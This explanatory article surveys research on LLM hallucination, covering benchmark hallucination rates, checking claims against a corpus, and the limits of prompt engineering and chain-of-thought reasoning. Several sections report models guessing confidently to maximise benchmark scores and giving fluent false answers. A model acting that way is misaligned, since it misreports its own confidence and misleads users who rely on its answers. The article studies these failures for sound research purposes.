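# Limits of single-document mitigations for LLM hallucination: prompt engineering, chain-of-thought and retrieval augmentation

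## Hallucination, and what it means to check an answer against a corpus

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. It computes which tokens are likely to come next, appends one, and repeats the step with the lengthened text. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers tune by training the program on huge collections of writing. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its weights alone, with no document supplied. Its context is all the text it receives before it answers, including the user's question and any instructions, worked examples or documents.

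A likely continuation is often true, since much of the training text is true. But the procedure has no step that checks whether it is, and Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, count the randomness of this kind of prediction among the major sources of hallucination. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or that the source given to the model does not support. The fluency makes hallucinations hard to spot, because a current model's false sentences read like its true ones. Earlier language models often produced plainly nonsensical text, so readers could spot their errors easily, as Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Hallucination*.

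Developers usually try one of three remedies first. They can write a better prompt, with clearer instructions or a few worked examples. They can have the model write out intermediate reasoning before its answer (chain of thought). Or they can search a document collection and put the results in the context before the model answers (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Xie, Jacobson and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-based Scientific Literature Analysis Using Peer Context Outlier Detection*, argue that none of the three compares what the model has extracted from one document with what related documents report. How much this matters depends on the type of error.

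### Two ways to be wrong

Researchers in this field first used the word hallucination for a fault in automatic summaries, which Li and colleagues describe as text unfaithful to the document being summarised. Once chatbots made it normal to ask a model questions without supplying a document, the word came to cover any false statement. The two senses are still confused, although they require different checks.

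A factual error is a statement that conflicts with real-world facts, whatever the supplied document contains. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that names Jeddah, rather than Riyadh, as the capital of Saudi Arabia. A statement is unfaithful if the supplied document contradicts it or does not support it, whether or not it is true. In another of their examples, a model receives a sentence about plastic pollution harming marine life and disrupting ocean ecosystems. Asked what harm plastic pollution does, it answers that plastic disrupts recycling in cities. That may be true, but the answer is unfaithful because the sentence does not mention recycling.

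Unfaithful statements are either intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the reference text, or extrinsic hallucinations, which add information it doesn't contain. Alansari and Luqman illustrate both with a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The answer "Charles Dickens" contradicts the text. An answer that correctly names Jane Austen and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797 goes beyond the text, though they note that the addition may well be accurate.

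A statement can be true but unfaithful to its source, or faithful but false. Suppose a paper misprints a measurement, and a model instead reports the correct figure, which it learned in training. The model's statement is true but unfaithful. That helps someone who wants to know the measurement, but someone compiling a table of what each paper reports now has a wrong entry and can't detect it without checking the paper.

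Li and colleagues sort hallucinations by what would fix them. Knowledge-based hallucinations occur when the model lacks a fact or fails to use one, and retrieval is the natural remedy. Logic-based hallucinations come from bad inference, and for these they look to reasoning methods. This classification is sensible for choosing a remedy but less helpful for judging whether the remedy has worked on a particular answer, because that depends on what information a checker would need to notice the error.

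### Counting hallucinations

Any measurement has to use one of the two senses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures factual error. Its questions cover 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering, and each has a short exact answer such as a date, a name or a number. The model gets no documents or tools, so the benchmark tests only parametric knowledge. The prompt instructs the model to answer only if it is confident and to prefer abstention (declining to answer) to a wrong answer. The published rates therefore already include the effect of this simple prompt engineering.

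A second model then sorts every reply into one of four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct. "25" is partially correct, being accurate but not at the level of detail requested. "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that it is not certain without checking a table counts as not attempted. From these counts Jackson and colleagues compute the hallucination rate:

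$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator excludes correct answers. If a model faces 100 questions, gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 20, its hallucination rate is 20/(20 + 0 + 20), or 50%, although it answered only 20% of all the questions wrongly. A model with 90 right, 5 wrong and 5 abstentions has the same rate but gives a quarter as many false answers. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one. Multiplying the rate by the share of questions the model failed to get right shows how often a user will meet a false answer on questions like these.

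A model can also lower its rate by abstaining, and one that abstained on every question would score a perfect 0%. On an earlier version of the benchmark, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for the small model MiniCPM5-1B. The formula implies that this model abstained or gave a partial answer on practically every question it could not get right. Jackson and colleagues therefore publish a net score beside the rate, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. A model that always abstains gets a net score of 0, which they concede would have placed fourth among the 36 models in their first round of tests.

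Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the benchmark in October, removing questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, adding new ones and fixing faulty ones. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, and each model answers them once, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. On its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a rate of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at their highest effort settings. The table compares four of these models; entries marked "about" are calculated from the published, rounded figures.

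| Model | Right, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | 46 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is nearly a real instance of the worked example above. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tie on net score, but Argon answers slightly under half the questions correctly and almost never gives a wrong answer on the rest, while Fable 5.1 answers two-thirds correctly and guesses at most of the others. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so a single score can't settle it. The accuracy ranking has since changed. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Claude Fable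 5.2 first for accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

These are large improvements. When Jackson and colleagues launched the benchmark in November 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about half of all questions wrongly. Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. Scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable, but most models score lower on version 1.1, so easier questions cannot explain the gains.

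AA-Omniscience supplies no documents, so even a 4% rate on it does not show how a model will treat a document it is given. Other benchmarks do test for statements that are unfaithful to a source. In Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark, models produce legal work from a set of source files. Artificial Analysis checks each piece of work against those files, and a piece that meets all the marking criteria but contains a material hallucination receives no credit. AA-Briefcase, the company's test of longer business projects, is less strict. The models that mark individual criteria are instructed not to fail a submission merely because they cannot open a source it cites. They judge whether a citation is present, specific and well formed, without seeing the cited file.

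The percentages also depend on the benchmark's answer key, which comes from documents that can themselves be wrong. Version 1.1 fixed ambiguous or erroneous questions, among other repairs. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 4.0% of the examples in AmbigQA, a question set meant to have a single answer per question, conflict with something else in the same copy of Wikipedia. A model that gave the conflicting answer would be marked wrong even if that answer was correct.

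### Testing one claim against many documents

Semnani and colleagues precisely defined what it means for a statement to contradict a corpus so that they could find places where Wikipedia contradicts itself. Their definitions apply to a language model's output with little change.

They begin by cutting text into atomic claims, which they call "atomic facts". An atomic claim is a short, self-contained statement that conveys one piece of information, so a reader can check it on its own. The sentence "François de Bourbon-Montpensier, born in 1492, received the duchy-peerage of Châtellerault in 1515" contains at least two. Checking them separately avoids a misleading verdict on the whole sentence when one is right and the other wrong.

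The next step is the entailment check, which means determining whether a text supports a claim, refutes it, or does neither. This task is called natural language inference (NLI). A person can do it, but at scale another language model normally does, and that model can make mistakes.

Now let *C* be a corpus, that is, a collection of documents *D*₁, *D*₂, …, *D*ₙ, and let *f* be an atomic claim. Semnani and colleagues call *f* inconsistent with the corpus if some set of documents *E* drawn from *C* refutes it:

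$$\mathrm{CLID}(C,f)=\text{True} \quad\text{if}\quad \exists\, E\subseteq C \ \text{ such that }\ \mathrm{NLI}(E,f)=\text{Refutes}$$

and False otherwise. (CLID stands for corpus-level inconsistency detection.) It matters that *E* is a set and not a single document. One document might date a treaty to the third year of a king's reign, and another might give the year of his accession. Neither alone refutes a claim about the year of the treaty, but the two together can.

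One refuting set is enough to show that a claim is inconsistent with the corpus, but showing that it is consistent requires ruling out every possible refuting set, which nobody can do for a corpus the size of Wikipedia. In practice, "consistent" means that a more or less thorough search found no contradiction.

The task also differs here from ordinary fact verification, which typically assumes that the corpus is consistent and so can stop at the first piece of evidence that supports or refutes the claim. For example, Wikipedia contains evidence that the duke of Châtellerault received his title in 1515. A verifier that finds this evidence will mark the claim as supported and stop, so it will miss a table elsewhere in Wikipedia that dates the creation of the title 23 years earlier, which was actually the year the duke was born.

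Although the claim is right here and the table is wrong, the claim is inconsistent by the definition because a document in the corpus refutes it. A result of True means only that the claim conflicts with the corpus, so a person or a further procedure still has to decide which is wrong. Semnani and colleagues accept this, and designed their system to show likely contradictions to human editors.

In their setting, *f* always comes from a document in the corpus. A corpus check for hallucination uses the same formula but takes *f* from a model's finished output, then compares it with documents in the corpus, looking for contradiction as well as support. A claim taken from Wikipedia has at least the article it came from behind it, while a claim taken from a model's output may have no document behind it. The absence of a contradiction is therefore weaker evidence for the model's claim, which could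 be true but not written down by anyone else, or invented and too obscure for anyone to have contradicted.

### Which errors need a second document

Suppose an engineer uses a model to collect the tensile strength of an alloy from published papers, and the true value is 540 megapascals (MPa). Four things can go wrong, and they differ in what it takes to catch them.

| Error | Example | Does rereading the one document catch it? | Are other documents needed? |
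|---|---|---|---|
| The model misreads the document | The paper gives 540 MPa; the model reports 450 | Yes | No, though an odd value may raise suspicion |
| The model adds an unsupported statement | The model adds that the samples were heat-treated for two hours; the paper does not mention it | Yes, as unsupported; rereading cannot settle whether it is true | Only to find out whether it is true |
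| The model recalls a falsehood | Asked with no paper supplied, the model answers 700 MPa | No, there is nothing to reread | Yes |
| The model faithfully repeats a document that is itself wrong | The paper misprints the figure as 940 MPa; the model reports 940 | No, rereading confirms the error | Yes |

The misreading and the unsupported addition are both unfaithful statements, and an entailment check of the output against the one paper can in principle expose either without a corpus. Other papers offer only indirect evidence of a misreading, because they concern the alloy's strength and the engineer is asking what this paper reports. If every similar paper gives a figure near 540, a reported 450 might be the model's error or an accurate record of an unusual result.

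When the model recalls a falsehood, it has no document to be unfaithful to, so the engineer needs to find at least one to check the answer against. Catching the misprint takes a second document that covers the same alloy and does not repeat the mistake. Whether to call the misprinted 940 a hallucination is partly a matter of taste. It is fluent and false, so it meets the definition above, but someone who cares only about faithfulness would reply that the model reproduced its source correctly. Either way, a false number ends up in the engineer's table. Errors in documents are not rare, at least in Wikipedia, where Semnani and colleagues estimate that 3.3% or more of the stated facts contradict another stated fact, and in any real contradiction at least one of the two statements is false.

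### The argument of Xie and colleagues

Xie and colleagues consider models that extract results from many scientific papers into a dataset, where a false value spreads to anything built on it. They propose comparing each extracted value with those from similar papers. Their argument is scattered across the introduction and the review of related work, but it can be put in order as four premises.

1. Some errors are invisible within one document. However carefully a person or a model rereads that document, nothing in it gives them away.
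2. Prompts add no evidence. Instructions and worked examples change how a model handles the text it already has, and bring in no further document that bears on the claim.
3. Reasoning adds no evidence. A chain of thought may make an answer hang together better, but the model composes it from the same context and the same weights.
4. Retrieval adds evidence before the answer but does not test the answer afterwards. Once the model has written its output, nothing in basic RAG goes back to the collection to see whether any document contradicts it.

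If all four hold, a developer could apply any or all of the three remedies and still deliver an unflagged statement that other documents in the collection refute. This matters because the standard advice is to combine the remedies. Alansari and Luqman found that no single approach removes hallucination completely, and they recommend joining prompting or reasoning methods with retrieval and further training.

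In these premises, "evidence" means text that supports or refutes the particular claim. A worked example in a prompt adds text, but an example about a different alloy has no bearing on a claim about this one. The second and third premises still allow that prompts and reasoning can be useful. Xie and colleagues credit prompting with guiding a model toward more reliable extractions, and chain of thought with improving logical consistency, but they object that neither verifies the result against anything outside the document.

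The first three premises stay close to what Xie and colleagues wrote, but the fourth takes more interpretation. Their abstract names only prompt engineering and chain of thought as methods that "focus on individual documents", and leaves retrieval out. When they discuss RAG elsewhere, they fault it for incomplete coverage, because the collection may lack recent or niche findings and the model cannot use what the search does not return. They even describe RAG as a way to "crosscheck extractions against authoritative sources", which sounds rather like the check that is supposed to be missing. The fourth premise rests on a broader remark in their introduction, made after they discuss all three remedies, that existing methods do not actively compare extracted data against related literature.

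The label "single-document" therefore fits some of the three remedies better than others. Taken literally, it describes a procedure in which the model has at most one document to work from and nobody compares the result with a second. Prompting and chain of thought fit this description well as they are usually used to extract data. The model reads one paper, records a value and moves on without comparing it with values from earlier papers.

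The label "single-document" does not fit RAG in the same way. A retrieval system commonly puts several documents in the context at once, and the model may even detect that two of them disagree. The criticism of RAG has to rest on when the comparison happens and how much of the corpus it covers. The search runs on the question, before there is an answer to check, so it returns documents that resemble the question and may miss one that would contradict the answer.

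## Prompt engineering: instructions and examples

Prompt engineering means choosing the instructions and examples in a model's context to get better answers. It does not change the model's weights or the parametric knowledge stored in them. But different wording can change which parts of that knowledge the answer draws on, what form the answer takes, and whether the model answers at all.

Prompt instructions can greatly change how often a model answers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. Given only the question, the model got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer 63.2%. When they added an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would earn credit, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and declined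 1.5%. The instruction added about six correct answers and 56 wrong ones per hundred questions.

A developer who wants fewer false statements will prompt the model to abstain more often. A lower hallucination rate can therefore mean that the model gave more correct answers or only that it gave fewer answers. Most of the measured benefit of prompting comes from the model giving fewer answers.

### With and without examples

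In zero-shot prompting, the model gets only an instruction. The engineer from the previous section might write, "Report the alloy's tensile strength in megapascals, or write 'not stated' if the paper does not give it." In few-shot prompting, the engineer adds a few solved examples for the model to follow, such as three excerpts from other papers, each with the correct table entry. This does not train the model, so the examples only have an effect while they are in the prompt.

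The best-known early measurements come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), which tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on trivia questions with no documents supplied. Adding examples to the prompt raised its score from 64.3% to 71.2% on TriviaQA and from 14.4% to 41.5% on WebQuestions. The examples dealt with other questions, so they can't have supplied the missing answers, and GPT-3 must already have stored much of what it needed. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 was unfamiliar with the style of the WebQuestions questions or answers. Developers have since trained models to follow instructions, and a plain request now achieves much of what examples achieved with GPT-3.

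Examples can also show the model that it may abstain. If one of the engineer's excerpts lacks a strength figure and the entry after it reads "not stated", the model can follow that pattern when the next paper lacks one too. This helps with missing values, but it doesn't help the model judge whether a value that is present is correct.

### Why a model guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a model trained only on true text will generally still produce some false statements. Their proof links generating false statements to the easier task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors.

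Take a finite set of plausible statements, made up of valid statements *V* and errors *E*. Build a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a sorter for this test: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and an error otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of the test that this sorter gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and let err be the probability that the model generates an error when it writes freely. Then

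$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The proof considers the two ways the sorter can fail. First, an error may have a probability above the threshold, so the model generates it with at least twice the weight it has in the test. Second, a valid statement may have a probability below the threshold. A calibrated model assigns its low-probability statements, taken together, about as much probability as they have in the training distribution. Valid statements that are each below 1/|*E*| can contribute at most |*V*|/|*E*| to that total, so the rest must come from errors. The term δ measures how far the model departs from calibration at the threshold, and the usual training objective pushes it towards zero.

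Each birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. A calibrated model that misclassifies 10% of birthday statements will generate false ones at least about 20% of the time.

Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. In Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of the argument, the hallucination rate on such arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once is Alan Turing's statistical estimate of how much remains unseen. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The later work extends this result to prompts and to training data that contains abstentions.

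Repetition doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Models have been notorious for inventing references, although publishers and authors mention a book or article in many places. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a different weakness, which is that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

The bound applies to a model that has only been pretrained. Later training can break the calibration that the proof depends on, and a model that abstains whenever it is unsure need not hallucinate at all. For this reason, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

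Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations on the tests developers use to choose between models. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only a little. On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and an abstention earns nothing, so a model tuned for high scores will guess. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It asks for three facts at a time and gives an abstention one point out of three, so abstaining scores better when a model would get fewer than one fact right on average. But a developer has little reason to optimise for a specialist test if doing so lowers scores on better-known ones.

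### Putting a price on a wrong answer

If guessing is a response to incentives, a prompt can try to change them. Kalai and colleagues propose adding a rule to each question. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is

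$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) A model that is 60% confident would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. At 80% it would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer. Setting *t* to 0.5 makes the penalty 1, which gives the net score used in AA-Omniscience, and setting it to 0 recovers ordinary accuracy, under which abstaining never pays.

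The rule works only if the model can estimate *p* and acts on the estimate. Kalai and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with four leading models, again on SimpleQA. The table gives average scores with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. For the last column, each model also answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not.

| Model | Penalty not stated in the prompt | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, two answers compared |
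|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model, and the models almost always abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But they still abstained too little with penalties of 3 and 9. Without the comparison of two answers, all four had negative average scores at those penalties, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. Either their confidence was too high or they failed to act on it, and better instructions can only partly make up for either problem.

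Developers who look only at accuracy might hesitate to adopt measures such as comparing two answers. When the prompt did not mention a penalty, this comparison cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its penalised score from 0.05 to 0.28.

### What abstention costs

A lower error rate among the answers given does not show that a model abstained on the right questions, because refusing at random also leaves fewer errors. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks this by letting the model answer or abstain, then making it give a best guess on every question it declined. This shows how many errors the abstentions prevented and how many correct answers they lost.

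They told the model to give a confidence score, listed the payoffs (+1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, +0.4 for abstaining) and added five general principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. They compared this prompt with the question alone and with the question plus permission to say "I don't know". The questions came from PopQA, which includes many about obscure people and things. For GPT-5 mini, their published rates give the following results.

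| Prompt | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |

I-CALM removed 32 wrong answers but also nine right ones. That is worthwhile wherever a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one, but it gave the user no additional correct answers. The model's underlying ability also changed little. Counting forced guesses, it got about 45% of answers right under I-CALM and about 48% under plain permission, compared with 45% when it simply answered.

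The plain permission was much less selective. It eliminated about half of GPT-5 mini's correct answers and made Meta's small Llama 3 8B model decline all but 0.2% of the questions. The longer prompt had little advantage on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which answered about 70% of questions under both prompts and got roughly 32% of those answers wrong. For GPT-5 mini, a simpler method did slightly better than I-CALM. Ranking the answers by stated confidence and keeping the same number would have left about 38 right and 18 wrong.

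The models probably don't weigh the payoffs as the arithmetic requires. With I-CALM's payoffs, answering beats abstaining only when *p* − (1 − *p*) exceeds 0.4, which means the model's confidence *p* must be above 70%. Yet only about 64% of the answers that GPT-5 mini chose to give were correct. Zong and colleagues also tried extreme values, such as a penalty of 100 points, which should make a model answer only when it is more than 99% sure. But changing the penalty had far less effect than changing the reward for abstaining. Announced payoffs therefore change behaviour, but a developer can't rely on a model to keep to a 70% threshold set in the prompt.

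An alternative is to take the decision to abstain away from the model. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) compares an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient with a program that blocks doubtful answers. The program checks whether three answers to the same question agree, whether the answer survives a rewording of the question, and how many of the answer's words occur in the supplied text. Ten of the 50 test items had a sufficient source. The other 40 had no usable evidence, conflicting sources, or a demand for a confident answer to an unanswerable question, so the right response was to abstain.

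The instruction cut the rate of unwarranted answers from 38% to 0% for GPT-4o mini, from 30% to 0% for GPT-4o and from 50% to 6% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The blocking program alone reduced the rates only to between 18% and 24%. It did badly on conflicting sources, where the two GPT-4o models often picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, and so looked reliable. However, the instruction made each of these two models decline one of the ten questions it could have answered, while the program blocked none of them. Ten questions are too few to estimate a rate. The reported 98% accuracy for the instructed models also needs careful interpretation, because it counts every correct abstention as a success and abstaining was correct for four-fifths of the items.

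Hintsanen then asked 100 questions with no source text and counted any answer as a failure, even a true one recalled from training. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained every time, but GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained only 62 times. The program stopped at least 98 answers from each model. This test measures how well models follow instructions more than how truthful they are. Still, the weakest model followed the instruction least, which matters because developers often choose small, cheap models for bulk extraction.

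### The same question in other words

Rewording a prompt can also change a model's answers for no good reason, even when its overall accuracy stays the same. Earlier researchers had found that rewording a benchmark's prompts barely changes a model's overall accuracy, and concluded that wording mattered little. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, looked at individual questions instead. A model can score 35% under two prompts while getting different questions right, or while changing from one wrong answer to another.

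On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, reordering the few-shot examples alone changed between 17% and 23% of the answers from the largest model tested in each of six families. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, shuffling the multiple-choice options changed between 31% and 61% of the answers. Llama 2 13B Chat had the highest rate, changing its answer on about 61% of the questions, while its accuracy stayed near 35% and varied by less than half a percentage point.

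These figures count a question as changed if any two of the tested prompts gave different answers, so they grow with the number of prompts tried. The models are old and small, none newer than Llama 3, and the procedure takes the model's most probable option as its answer instead of letting it write one. Current models may well be steadier. Whatever the exact percentages, stable accuracy is not evidence that a particular answer is stable.

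A consistent answer can also be wrong. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of a question about treating a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B changed its answer when the options were reordered, while the version trained to follow instructions always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. Comparing replies to several wordings of the question would show that the first model's answer was unstable, but it would make the second model's dangerous answer look trustworthy. Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent in this way, probably because its questions target myths that are widespread on the web, whereas far more of the errors on Med-HALT looked like guesses.

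The wording of a question also matters when it affects which documents a search returns. Ganesh and colleagues gave models Wikipedia passages retrieved by matching words, and reworded the questions automatically. With the passages, the models answered more questions correctly and consistently. But on many questions where a model had previously repeated one error, its answer now varied with the wording. Rewording also changed the retrieved document most often for questions with unstable answers. The researchers did not check that every rewording kept the question's meaning, so some of this variation may be legitimate. Even so, two people who ask the same thing in different words may get answers based on different documents, and a passage that contradicts the answer may turn up for only one of them.

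### Whether a prompt adds evidence

Xie and colleagues' argument depends on the premise that a prompt adds no evidence about the claim in question. This premise holds for ordinary instructions and for examples about other cases, but not for a prompt that contains a relevant document. If the engineer pastes a second paper on the same alloy into the prompt, or happens to use one as a worked example, the model has new text that may support or refute the value in the first. Finding that second paper, however, is a form of manual retrieval.

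Instructions can also ask for a comparison, and Hintsanen's results with conflicting sources suggest that even a general instruction to abstain can help a model react to a disagreement in its context. But the model can compare only what is in the context. With the paper that misprints 540 MPa as 940, an instruction to report only what the paper states yields 940. A strict confidence target yields the same answer, because the model can be confident, correctly, that the paper reports 940.

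A better prompt might ask whether 940 MPa is plausible for this alloy. The model would then draw on its parametric knowledge, which comes from many documents, and for a common steel this might well expose the misprint. I think this is the most serious difficulty for the premise, because a prompt that adds no evidence can still make the model use evidence it absorbed in training.

 

To that extent the premise is too strong, but the help is least dependable for the claims that matter most to someone mining the scientific literature. The strength of a new alloy may appear in the training text once or not at all, and Kalai and colleagues' bound predicts the most errors on such facts. If the model does flag the figure as doubtful, the engineer can't see which documents, if any, led it to do so.

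## Chain-of-thought reasoning

A model may have stored a fact, or have the relevant figures in its context, and still answer wrongly because it fails to use them. Chain of thought is the usual remedy for such failures. The model may write thousands of extra tokens, which makes answers slower and more expensive, but it needs no new documents.

Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). The worked examples in their few-shot prompts showed the reasoning as well as the answer, and the model followed the same pattern. An instruction such as "Let's think step by step" has much the same effect without examples. The exact phrase seems to matter little. Kumar, Nathani and colleagues tried several on small samples of questions in *Improving the Reliability of LLMs* (2025) and saw only minimal differences.

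Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step without being asked. The model attempts many problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. Users can often set how long these reasoning models reason, or switch the reasoning off. Asking such a model to think step by step makes little difference. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested the instruction on four reasoning models. Scores on factual questions rose by 0.8 percentage points on average, while three of the four models did slightly worse at mathematics.

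### Why written steps help

A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer 17 × 24 at once, it must fit all the work into the computation before the first digit. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, each step is easy, and the model can read both results from its context when it adds them to get 408.

Reasoning helps in the same way with factual questions that take several steps. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro who would have been Prime Minister when Princess Diana was ten, had she been born three years earlier. With 256 reasoning tokens, the model worked out only the new birth year, 1958, and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it also worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968, and correctly answered Harold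 Wilson.

Chain-of-thought reasoning helps more with problems whose answers can be derived than with questions that require recalling facts. An arithmetic problem contains everything needed to derive its answer, but a model cannot deduce a stranger's date of birth if it hasn't stored it. When Ma and Hewitt switched reasoning on in GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, its score rose from 25.9% to 80.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems and from 45.2% to 60.1% on the trivia questions of TriviaQA.

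Fifteen points is still a lot for questions that mostly need no deduction. Reasoning can also make some correct answers wrong even when overall accuracy rises. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared the answers of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to the same TriviaQA questions with and without reasoning. Reasoning turned 11.7% of the answers from wrong to right and 7.5% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose by only about four points. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can change its answer between two runs with identical settings. But the reasoning behind the answers that became wrong often contained phrases such as "Wait, no, maybe that's not right", which suggests that reasoning sometimes led the model to abandon a correct answer.

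### More reasoning, more attempts

Zhao and colleagues tested whether more reasoning helps further, using 14 reasoning models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba without access to documents or tools. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects what people commonly look up, and all 824 from FRAMES, which often requires several steps (for example, naming the Pink Floyd album that came out in the year Picasso died). They told most models to answer only when sure, but dropped this instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because it made them decline over 80% of questions.

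They lengthened each model's reasoning by raising its effort setting or token allowance, where it had one. For the open DeepSeek and Qwen models, they appended the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop, which made it continue.

Accuracy barely changed for most models when they reasoned at greater length. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy stayed almost the same on all three benchmarks. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B gained three to five points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. The two Gemini 2.5 models gained over six points on SimpleQA when their reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because the lower limit had cut off their reasoning before it was finished. Doubling the limit to 2,048 tokens brought no further improvement.

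Longer reasoning often made wrong answers more common. Zhao and colleagues report a hallucination ratio, the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. On SimpleQA, longer reasoning raised this ratio by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B. The ratio is not comparable with the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate, which leaves correct answers out of its denominator. A model with 40 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 40 abstentions has a ratio of 20% but an AA-Omniscience rate of 20/60, or 33%.

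The increase came mainly from questions the models had previously declined. Of the new wrong answers that GPT-OSS-20B gave on SimpleQA at high effort, 95% were to questions on which it had abstained at low effort. The reverse happened in two models whose ratio fell. When xAI's Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer on SimpleQA, it abstained in 93% of cases and answered correctly in 7%. So longer reasoning mostly changed how often the models answered, as the abstention instructions in the previous section did, but the developer did not choose the direction of the change.

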